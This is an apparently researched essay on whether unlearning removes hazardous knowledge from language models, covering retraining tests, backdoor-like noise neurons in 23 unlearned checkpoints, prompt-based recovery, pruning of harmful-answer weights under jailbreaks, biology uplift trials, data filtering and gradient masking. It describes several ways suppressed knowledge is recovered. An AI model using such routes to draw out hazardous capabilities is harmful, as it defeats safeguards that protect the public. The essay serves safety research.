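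Whether knowledge is gone or only hidden matters when someone tries to recover it. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most added safeguards end up with pressures towards harm competing against pressures away from it, whereas nobody can draw out a capability that a model doesn't have. A developer who could show that the knowledge is gone could argue that the model is *unable* to do a certain kind of harm, but showing only that its answers are blocked or disrupted wouldn't support that argument.

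### A test with independent facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave a strict definition of removal and a way to test for it. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Imagine a world in which the WHO began in 1949, a model learned that year, and a developer then made the model unlearn it. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should be the same as in our world, apart from the randomness of training. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, the condition is

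$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Someone who studied the unlearned weights would learn nothing about which year is right. The definition only suits facts that nobody could guess, since anyone who knows what the WHO is can rule out most of history.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real language model, and Deeb and Roger saw problems with the usual substitutes. Probes read activations, so they can miss information in the weights. For instance, probes do badly on models treated with RMU, even though some of the knowledge can still be recovered. Other researchers had measured how quickly a model relearns what it supposedly forgot, but no agreed number of training steps separates hidden knowledge from removed knowledge, and some methods are designed to make retraining slow.

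They solved this by using facts that are independent of each other, as Guo and colleagues did with their athletes. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Any of the remaining facts that the model could now recall must have been in the weights already, since the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another.

Deeb and Roger used four collections of facts: the years of major twentieth-century events, MMLU questions grouped into subjects with little overlap, WMDP questions with most overlapping ones removed, and random birth years for invented people. They ran most experiments on Llama 3 8B. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which trains a model to assign lower probability to the text it should forget while preserving its performance on other text. They applied these methods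 to plain sentences but tested the models with multiple-choice questions, because a method that affects only one format hasn't removed the fact. The main results cover only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material they were supposed to retain.

For facts learned in pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, at least 88% of the accuracy came back with every method. The measure is

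$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

with both accuracies taken on the facts left out of the retraining.

A model that had lost all the knowledge could still guess, so its recovery rate would be above zero. If the original model gets 60% of four-option questions right and the unlearned one gets 53%, the recovery rate is 88%. A model with nothing left would score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. If we count only accuracy above chance, the unlearned model has recovered 28 of 35 points, or 80%. The 88% figure probably overstates the recovery a little, but not enough to change the conclusion that most of the information had stayed in the weights.

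A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone than a high rate would be that it is only hidden, because any actual test tries only a few attacks. Deeb and Roger define the ideal unlearning method as the one that leaves the least for the best possible attack to recover.

Unlearning looked more robust on the invented birth years, which the models had learned in a short extra phase of training, than on facts from pretraining. Benchmarks that teach a model new facts and then try to remove them may therefore make a method look more thorough than it would be on real hazardous knowledge. For the same reason, the imaginary bakers in the experiment proposed earlier would need to be in the main training data, not added at the end.

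### How 23 unlearned models hide their answers

Deeb and Roger showed that knowledge came back, but not how the models had hidden it. In the second part of their November 2026 work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap studied public checkpoints (saved versions of models) that had gone through unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity material, 23 of them according to the news site Infobae. The checkpoints' accuracy on the standard test had dropped towards chance, while their general performance held up. Shone and Dunlap examined whether the facts remained and how each family of methods had lowered the score.

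Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities that a model gives to the text of each answer, as well as to the letters A to D. The two measures can lead to different conclusions about what the model knows. If a question about Australia's capital lists Sydney, Canberra, Perth and Hobart, a damaged model might give every letter a probability near 0.25 but still give the word "Canberra" a much higher probability than the other three cities.

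In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the original model had got right. But many of those original right answers may have been guesses. Zephyr-7B scored 44% on these questions before unlearning, and if it knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest, over 40% of its right answers would be guesses. Some guesses depend on which option sounds most plausible, and that preference could survive even if the knowledge were gone. The evidence from inside the models is therefore more convincing than the count of 14.

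The unlearning methods that do best on the standard test work like a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in this case text about cybersecurity. After unlearning, certain neurons fire 20 to 100 times more strongly on such text, according to Infobae, but remain weak on other text. The extra firing adds noise that ruins the calculation of the answer.

A rough calculation suggests that a few dozen neurons could add noise larger than the residual stream. Suppose the stream has length 10 and each neuron used to add a vector of length 0.1. If a neuron now fires 50 times more strongly, it adds a vector of length 5. Thirty-six such neurons writing in unrelated directions would add noise of length about 30, three times the length of the stream. RMU's training loss favours this sort of change because it pushes activations on forget-set text towards a long random vector.

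Other methods appear to let the model compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. They include gradient ascent, two related methods called NPO and SimNPO, and TAR, which was meant to withstand later retraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that neurons that were already active on all kinds of text fire 3 to 50 times more strongly after removal, and hundreds of times more strongly with TAR. The damage therefore isn't confined to cybersecurity.

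In some of the checkpoints, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the lost answers rank first again. Restoring random neurons had almost no effect. The restored neurons probably didn't hold the missing knowledge themselves, because a few dozen neurons are enough to disrupt the answers to many questions but likely too few to store them. When Shone and Dunlap traced individual facts in the first part of their work, 凤凰网 reports, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to make the model get a single fact wrong for 15 of the 18 facts.

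For two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT (RMU's predecessor), much of the damage came from a single shift that cybersecurity text caused in the activations. The correct answer ranked first on 32% to 47% of questions with that shift and on 72% to 84% without it.

The work on individual facts also suggests what a real loss might look like. When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons that helped a model recall the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Borges is another famous Latin American writer, so the answer fits the remaining clues. A tester who sees only the output could easily mistake this for ordinary confusion, or for a sign that the model is withholding the right answer.

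### Facts outside the forget set

Shone and Dunlap doubt that developers can make a trained model completely forget cybersecurity facts that weren't in the forget set. Their doubt extends beyond current methods, and it matters because no developer can list every hazardous fact.

Suppose a developer trains a model to forget the cities of 100 imaginary bakers, then tests it on 100 others. Erasing only the listed facts should leave the others intact, since nothing about one baker's city indicates which weights hold another's. If the model's score on the unlisted bakers also falls to chance, the training must have changed how the model handles something that all these texts share, such as the subject of bakers. That would be evidence that the training suppressed the whole topic rather than selectively erasing the listed facts.

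That would explain why they also suspect, according to Infobae, that a method that truly erased the information might not do well on current tests. WMDP rewards methods that generalise from the forget set to new questions, and the easiest way to generalise may be to detect the subject and add noise. If so, researchers who keep tuning methods to lower WMDP scores will tend to select methods that hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

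The other reason for doubt, according to Inc. Russia's summary, is that facts share neurons, so removing knowledge completely could harm useful and safe abilities.

The argument from independence seems strong for isolated facts, such as which flaw affects which version of a program, but it is weaker for connected knowledge. A model that lost a basic principle might also lose many conclusions that depend on it, including some that were never in the forget set. Inc. Russia also notes that the study covers only particular systems and methods, so it doesn't prove complete removal impossible in every model. Shone and Dunlap suggest keeping the dangerous information separate from the start of training, which avoids having to find it afterwards.

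The checkpoints were public research models, not Anthropic's commercial systems, and the study didn't test whether any of them could help someone carry out an attack. Ranking the right answer first out of four shows recognition, and many people who can recognise an answer in a quiz couldn't produce it unprompted. So the 14 checkpoints may retain less usable knowledge than the figure suggests. But if the facts were gone, the models shouldn't be able to recognise the answers either.

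### Other evidence from 2025 and 2026

A study by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts found that supposedly forgotten knowledge can sometimes be recovered without retraining. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), a Microsoft Research post, reports that standard tests could suggest successful forgetting, but that the results changed when the researchers used different questions and prompts. The supposedly forgotten facts came back in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). Knowledge that returns without any change to the weights was clearly suppressed, even by the lenient criterion in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*.

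Some evidence suggests the same pattern holds beyond hazardous knowledge. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) describes 2024 work on toxic language by Andrew Lee and colleagues. Training a model to prefer polite answers left the vectors that promote toxic words largely in place, and many small changes elsewhere let the model bypass them. Atil and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that the places where models store factual knowledge stay mostly the same after pretraining, while the directions associated with refusal change substantially. Later training may be better at changing how a model uses its knowledge than at changing the knowledge itself.

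Atil and colleagues propose an improved version of RMU. They acknowledge that a lot of information can remain in the weights after unlearning, yet they judge success by WMDP accuracy, which they weigh against MMLU accuracy. Their method lowers WMDP accuracy more than earlier versions of RMU on three of four open models. These results show that the method suppresses knowledge better, but they can't show whether it also removes more of it.

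A more selective method may be the best counterexample so far. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, agree that existing techniques "consistently fail to remove dangerous knowledge". They attribute part of this failure to updates that also change general representations. Their method uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to identify directions that many texts share. It removes those directions before calculating the update, so training mainly changes what is specific to the target facts.

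This fits the evidence from the 23 checkpoints fairly well. If unlearning works by disturbing something that all cybersecurity text shares, a little training on related text could repair it and so recover every fact at once. An update that targets what is specific to each fact leaves no shared damage to repair.

According to the NeurIPS abstract, CIR lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on biology questions 30 times more than Circuit Breakers, the best earlier method, and its accuracy on cybersecurity questions 6 times more. These drops were measured after durability testing. The ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying scores. If Circuit Breakers lowered biology accuracy by half a point, for example, CIR lowered it by 15 points, which would be a real improvement but far from complete removal. CIR also has to be given the facts it removes, so it doesn't address Shone and Dunlap's worry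 about facts that nobody listed.

The LessWrong post describes a different method, which trains a new model to copy an unlearned one. *Bitter Lessons* started with an "oracle", a model that shows the ideal behaviour after unlearning. The researchers trained two other models to match its outputs, one starting from an ordinary trained model that had the unwanted ability and the other from random weights. Both came to behave much like the oracle. When the researchers then retrained all three on the forget set, the model that originally had the ability regained it quickly, while the oracle and the model that started from random weights resisted relearning much better.

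This clearly shows that a model's outputs alone aren't enough to determine whether the knowledge is gone. Two models gave nearly the same outputs, but only one still had knowledge that could be recovered. The result also suggests that training a new copy helps remove the knowledge, although it takes far more compute than editing the old one.

### Checking claims of removal from the inside

Interpretability has so far been better at exposing hidden knowledge than at removing it. Shone and Dunlap needed to find only which neurons had changed, what those neurons added to the residual stream, and whether the right answer still appeared partway through the model's computation. Because these are questions about influence, they could answer them without finding weights that exclusively store facts about cybersecurity.

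A developer could run a similar check before relying on an unlearned model. The developer has both the original and the edited weights, and can compare how strongly each neuron fires on hazardous and ordinary text. A few neurons that fire dozens of times more strongly on one subject would suggest a backdoor. An answer that is present in the middle layers but missing from the output would suggest late suppression. Retraining tests would also reveal that some knowledge remains, but they give only a single number and don't show which part of the method went wrong.

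The check can disprove a claim of removal but can't confirm one, because a model may hold the right answer in a form that the tool can't read, as with the probes that failed on RMU models. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) treats polysemantic neurons as a key limit on current methods and uses a newer framework to test erasure more exactly. For now, though, an internal check can't replace retraining tests. In the nine other checkpoints in Shone and Dunlap's study, for example, the correct answer no longer ranked first on most of the questions they used to get right. Those models may have lost the facts, or the noise in them may be stronger.

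## Can hazardous knowledge be separated from legitimate science?

Even if a method could truly erase knowledge, someone would still have to decide what to erase, which is hard in biology. A vaccine developer has to know how a virus enters cells, how to grow it in a laboratory and how it changes over time, and a person who wanted to cause an outbreak would need much of the same knowledge. If biology has no clean boundary between hazardous and legitimate knowledge, a model that learned it from ordinary textbooks and papers probably has none in its weights either. This is consistent with the side effects described earlier, such as the fall in introductory virology scores after RMU and the general damage from strong clamping.

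But the argument treats hazardous knowledge as a single category. A dangerous project would draw on specific facts, general science and the skill of combining them, and these overlap with legitimate work to very different degrees.

### Facts, science and skill

Vanilla growing is a harmless example. In the early nineteenth century, growers outside Mexico had vines that flowered but hardly ever produced pods. General botany explained how pollen turns a flower into a fruit, but the growers lacked a specific fact, how to pollinate the vanilla flower quickly by hand. Finding it also took skill, because someone had to notice the problem, suspect pollination and test the idea.

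A developer could delete the hand technique from a model while leaving its knowledge of botany almost intact. Deleting what it knows about pollination would make it useless to anyone who grows fruit, and deleting its ability to diagnose problems would also make it worse at helping with bicycle repairs. Entanglement is therefore a weak objection to removing specific facts, a strong objection to removing general science, and a nearly decisive objection to removing the diagnostic skill. However, a model that keeps the science and the skill may work out a deleted fact, as botanists once did, and this will probably happen more often as models get better at reasoning.

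WMDP is poorly suited to testing how far specific facts can be separated, because it leaves out the most dangerous facts and tests neighbouring ones. A method tuned to lower WMDP scores therefore has to remove knowledge close to ordinary science. This choice may explain some of the collateral damage in earlier experiments. Removing only the most dangerous facts might do less harm, but demonstrating this publicly would require publishing them.

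### A shared mechanism for harmful answers

There is evidence of a boundary inside some models, though it doesn't run between hazardous and harmless facts. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that a model uses to write harmful answers once its refusals have failed. For each weight $W$ they calculated

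$$I(W) = W\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W},$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the model is likely to write a given harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes the loss by about $-I(W)$. If $W$ is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2, then $I(W)$ is −0.1, and zeroing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely.

The researchers ranked weights in this way, exempted those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and pruned the top of the list by setting those weights to zero. They pruned about 0.0005–0.001% of all weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. A classifier rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 1 (full and specific help). The table gives scores under a strong attack that had already disabled refusals, for pruning settings that lowered accuracy on trivia questions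 by at most five percentage points.

| Model | Trained to refuse? | Harmfulness, before → after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Yes | 0.79 → 0.14 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | Yes | 0.64 → 0.03 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Yes | 0.66 → 0.06 | 91% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Not explicitly | 0.66 → 0.58 | 12% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after fine-tuning on examples | Partly | 0.60 → 0.37 | 38% |
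| OLMo 3 7B, after preference training | Yes | 0.64 → 0.11 | 83% |

The two OLMo rows are checkpoints of the same model, before and after a stage that trains it to give acceptable answers rather than unacceptable ones. Pruning worked much better after that stage, which suggests that safety training concentrates the production of harmful answers in a few weights. The Llama results also support this explanation. Under a weaker attack, pruning reduced harmfulness by 92% in the version trained to refuse and by 48% in the version without that training. Pruning also worked well on the Qwen models that had no safety training, which seems to conflict with the explanation. However, those models already refused some requests, and Orgad and colleagues suspect that the models' pretraining text included examples of refusal.

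The same weights contributed to very different kinds of harmful output. Weights that the researchers selected using only requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Pruning the selected weights left most other abilities largely intact, with the largest loss in following instructions. Pruning random weights of similar size had almost no effect. None of the five test categories was specifically about biological or chemical weapons, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

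### Why this does not separate the knowledge

Writing malware and writing hate speech require almost none of the same facts. If pruning the same small set of weights impairs a model's ability to produce both, those weights probably do something more general than store facts about either, such as turning what the model knows into a compliant answer.

Other results from Orgad and colleagues support this reading. Pruned models could still explain why a request was dangerous. Retraining on 30 harmful examples brought back most of the harmful output, although some answers had the form of harmful instructions without the substance. Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model everything it could then write about. When the researchers used the same method with trivia questions to try to prune factual knowledge, general knowledge and harmful output declined together, roughly in proportion. That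 is some evidence for entanglement, although trivia covers many subjects and a single field of virology might be easier to isolate.

The pruning suppresses harmful answers but leaves much of the knowledge in place, so a person might still get a hazardous fact by asking for it in the language of vaccine research. The experiments didn't test this, but they did test whether the models refused harmless requests. After pruning, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2%. The larger Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, often after an apology. Models learn to refuse some financial requests, such as those about insider trading, and the pruning apparently extended those refusals to the rest of the subject.

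So training can create a boundary inside a model even where the subject has none. This boundary follows the kinds of request that developers trained the model to refuse, and it can't be more precise about dual-use biology than that training was.

### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language

If harmful answers and the knowledge behind them are different targets, they may need different methods. Atil and colleagues compared removing dangerous knowledge with removing toxic language in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their loss function for knowledge, a variant of RMU, reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while a loss designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%.

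The second loss uses probes that detect toxic text at several layers. It trains the model to make its activations on such text perpendicular to each probe's direction. The method needed several layers because the directions differed a lot between them, often with a cosine similarity below 0.5. In Llama, changing one or two layers barely affected toxicity, while changing three or more usually worked better.

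The knowledge method did well on three of the four models but failed on Llama, where a combined score for forgetting and general ability fell from 0.29 to zero. Under Atil and colleagues' definition, a score of zero here means that general accuracy had dropped to chance. They don't report the reverse test, using the toxicity loss to remove dangerous knowledge. The study therefore shows that one method for removing knowledge transfers badly to toxicity, but it doesn't show that dangerous knowledge and toxicity have separate locations.

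Toxicity needs its own method, even though hate speech and malware share the weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned. Writing working malware requires much more information than writing an abusive message, so removing technical knowledge should affect mainly the malware. Interfering with the production of harmful answers can affect both.

### Why a capability may have no single location

A laboratory project takes recall, planning, troubleshooting and tool use. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested one part of this by giving AI agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics work up to a decision and asking what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply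 it. The exact scores are uncertain because each agent tried only 20 tasks, once each.

Agents do better on some other tasks that combine fields. According to *ABC-Bench* (2026), leading agents match or exceed human experts on computer-based tasks that need both biology and programming. One older model also wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA successfully. The same abilities are likely to speed up medical research and lower the expertise needed for misuse, according to the paper.

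Such a capability shares components with the model's other work, and one component can compensate for weakness in another. An agent that has lost a fact can search for it, and one that plans badly can succeed by trying many times. Part of the capability is outside the model, in the search engine, the robot or the person doing the lab work, and editing the weights would not remove that part.

### From test questions to the laboratory

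The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closer than WMDP to measuring practical skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the Center for AI Safety published it in April 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that they developed the test's 322 questions on practical laboratory work with 57 expert virologists. A typical question concerns an experiment that has gone wrong. The person or model has to pick out every correct statement from a list, and random guessing on a list of five would succeed about 3% of the time.

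On a virology test described in *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered. By May 2026 the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a later version of the test, with 279 questions, as a measure of practical knowledge that excludes explicitly hazardous material. The forum post calls expert troubleshooting "inherently dual-use", and a developer probably could not remove it from a model without making the model less useful to virologists.

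Two studies published in February 2026 examined whether models of that generation help beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Hindustan Times reported that they scored 28% on the VCT, slightly above the experts' average. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't using them as effectively as possible. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, though each answered many questions.

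The other study took place in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. For eight weeks from June to August 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model virus production, using a harmless virus. The AI group had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through.

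Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group got further through most procedures. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a substantial one. Far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, and the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial found no significant uplift, but this is weak evidence that AI gave none.

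Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which seems to support the common view that novices mainly lack hands-on skill that text can't teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) complicate that view in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. With colleagues at SecureBio and the policy institute RAND, they reread the participants' notebooks and conversations for one core task. Sixty people in the AI group had requested materials for it, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But only 29 people used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate among those 29 was up to 41%, about twice the 21% based on the original count.

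Many of the others had failed before their manual skill mattered, often after bad advice from a model. They had the necessary data but needed a correct analysis of it, so they weren't held back by the lack of a rare fact either. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial's result is a poor guide to current systems. Active Site, the organisation behind the trial, planned a follow-up for later in 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December.

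Models from the same period made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based problems but did not clearly help them finish laboratory work. Conversely, a model edited to remove knowledge could do badly on questions but still help with planning and analysis.

### When removing a few facts could be enough

There is still a narrower hope that a few rare facts are the bottleneck for the worst kinds of misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, lack of practical experience offers less protection than many people assume, and withholding key information matters more.

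How much it helps to remove a fact from a model depends on how else the user could get it. Let $p$ be the chance that a user obtains the fact with the original model, and $q$ the chance with the edited one, by any route, including a search or the model's own reasoning. If everything else stays the same, the edit multiplies the user's chance of success by $q/p$. For a fact in every textbook, $p$ might be 0.90 and $q$ 0.85, so the edit makes almost no difference. For a fact that appears only in a few obscure papers, $p$ might still be 0.90 but $q$ only 0.10, so the chance of success falls by a factor of nine. Removal is therefore most promising for facts that are rare, necessary and hard to deduce. The number of such facts is an empirical question, and the people best able to answer it have good reasons not to publish a list.

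Researchers could test the idea on a harmless project that depends on an obscure technique, like the one for vanilla. They would train one model on a full set of text and another on the same text with the technique removed. They would first check whether the second model can work out the technique from a description of the problem. If it can, removing the technique from the training text offers little protection against a user who asks good questions.

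They would then give novices the internet alone, the full model, or an edited model with the technique removed. If novices mainly need that fact, those with the edited model should do no better than those with only the internet, even though both models should score equally well on general botany. If novices mainly need skill in combining knowledge, they should do almost as well with the edited model as with the full one. Reading the participants' notebooks, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, would show what each failed attempt lacked.

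Completion rates were low in the laboratory trial, which suggests that this project would need to be easier or its trial much larger. Distinguishing a 5% success rate from a 10% one takes about 430 people per group at the usual statistical standards. Even a clear result for vanilla would not show how many facts about weapons are similar. Researchers mostly can't test that directly, because making components of a biological weapon to measure uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times.

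## Can training confine hazardous knowledge to parts that can be removed?

Most of the methods so far search a finished model for knowledge that could be almost anywhere in its weights. A developer who controls the training can instead decide in advance where that knowledge will go. The simplest option is to leave hazardous documents out of the training data, which researchers call data filtering. Alternatively, the developer can train on those documents but let them change only certain weights, then delete those weights before release. Both approaches avoid the need to search for the knowledge afterwards, but they require someone to identify the hazardous text before training.

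### Leaving the documents out

If a filter catches every relevant document, training on the remaining text produces a matching model that never saw the hazardous material, which most removal experiments lack for comparison. This model can state the missing facts only if it infers them from the rest of its training text or is later trained on the missing documents. In the second case, it learns the facts for the first time rather than recovering hidden knowledge.

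*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering on language models with about 7 billion parameters. The filtered models kept their general abilities and withstood up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of further training on the missing subject, whereas a few hundred steps are often enough to undo unlearning. The researchers, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, were mainly concerned with open-weight models.

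In August 2025, Anthropic published a study in which its researchers filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, count it among several studies in which filtering weakened a model on the removed subject and left its other abilities largely intact, but they are less optimistic about the durability of filtering.

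Their own experiment, which involved several researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, used protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as ordinary language models learn from text. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and filtering their training data has been the main safeguard. The team trained versions of one such model, ESM-2, with and without viral proteins in the data, and compared versions of the same size. In the largest, with 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124. Predictions for other proteins were essentially unchanged. When the filter covered only some families of viruses, the models generally got worse on those families and not on others.

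The filter was selective, but further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance. This took less than 80 US dollars of computing time, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in the 7-billion-parameter language model would also cost less than 100 dollars. Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim now looks too strong, at least for an attacker who has the right data.

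These prices are the cost of teaching a model a narrow subject, and they don't show that the filtered models kept the knowledge. They leave out the cost of finding and preparing the material, which is small for proteins because most of the sequences are public. Filtering should protect better where the removed documents are rare, although an attacker who has them could also put them in the prompt.

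Filtering out documents about a subject may also leave a model with some knowledge of it. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that models can sometimes regain excluded knowledge quickly, and that simple probes can find signals relevant to misuse in models trained on filtered data. A model can learn part of what it needs to know about viruses from non-viral proteins.

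### The problem of labels

Training sets are too large for people to read, so developers rely on low-compute classifiers to find hazardous documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance*. It caught 98% of the relevant documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant (its precision). The filter discarded over 8% of the training data.

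If these rates held for a collection of a million documents and the filter removed 80,000, about 35,000 of those would be relevant and 45,000 would not. The filter would miss about 700 other relevant documents. A stricter threshold would catch some of the 700 but remove more ordinary science. Some hazardous passages also appear in otherwise harmless documents, so a filter that works on whole documents must either remove the harmless text along with the passage or keep both.

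Shilov and colleagues worry that the 700 will matter more as models get better at learning from a few examples. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford offer some evidence to the contrary in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, and report that filtering can tolerate noisy labels if the developer uses enough computing power for pretraining.

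Even if filtering made no errors, it would still produce one model with one set of knowledge. A company that wanted to offer virology knowledge to vetted vaccine laboratories and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models.

### Choosing which weights can learn

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses both problems by limiting which weights each batch of training text can change. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch and the training program calculates the loss, which is high when the model predicted the text badly. In the backward pass, the program calculates each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The program can mask a weight for a particular batch by setting its gradient to zero, so that the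 batch has no effect on that weight.

Shilov and colleagues published a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) in December 2025. In each layer, they reserve a small group of MLP neurons and one attention head for the subject they want to be able to remove. The training rule depends on the text's label.

| Text | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | Uses the whole model | Only the reserved weights |
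| Labelled as safe to keep | Reserved weights set to zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | Uses the whole model | All weights |

Suppose the reserved subject is baking. When the model processes a labelled text about sourdough, it can use everything it has learned about English and chemistry, but only the reserved weights change. When it processes a text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. At the end of training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. If they had stayed on for the safe texts, this might damage the whole model, because the other weights could have come to depend on them.

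Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations in some layers. This also changes the gradients that reach earlier weights, which disrupts training more. It also lets text on the reserved subject change some weights outside the reserved part. Masking the gradients of the weights instead avoids both effects.

### Why unlabelled text drifts to the reserved part

In practice, much of what the model learns from a recipe the classifier misses still ends up in the reserved part, even though the recipe can change every weight in the model (third row of the table). Researchers call this absorption.

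A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. As described earlier, neuron $i$ adds its fixed vector $v_i$, multiplied by its firing strength $a_i$, to the residual stream. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the MLP's output. The gradient for $v_i$ is then $a_i g$, and a training step of size $\eta$ changes $v_i$ by $-\eta\, a_i g$. Holding the firing strength constant, the neuron's contribution on the same text changes by

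$$\Delta(a_i v_i) = -\eta\, a_i^2\, g .$$

Training on labelled recipes has already made some reserved neurons specialize in baking. If one of these fires at 5 on an unlabelled recipe and a general neuron fires at 0.5, the reserved neuron's contribution changes 100 times as much. This makes it more useful on the next recipe, so the division tends to reinforce itself. Real training programs rescale their updates, which would alter the ratio. There are also many more general neurons than reserved ones, so the rest of the model will still learn some of the recipe.

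Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They turned the masks off and measured how much each language would change each group of weights, relative to the size of the weights. Spanish text would change the reserved weights more than the others, and English text would do the opposite. However, English would change the other weights only slightly more than Spanish would. They suspect that the direction of an update matters as well as its size.

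Their measurements of leakage are more convincing. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had trained on all the English text and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007 .$$

A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 1, because the model would learn from all of it as usual.

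This test was probably easier than real use, because the researchers chose at random which Spanish texts to leave unlabelled. A real classifier tends to miss the texts that look least like its examples. The specialist neurons are also least likely to fire on those texts, so absorption may be weakest on the texts the classifier misses, where the developer needs it most. A developer could check this by labelling texts on every kind of bread except sourdough, then testing whether deleting the reserved part also removes the model's knowledge of sourdough.

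### Removing biology from a model of Wikipedia

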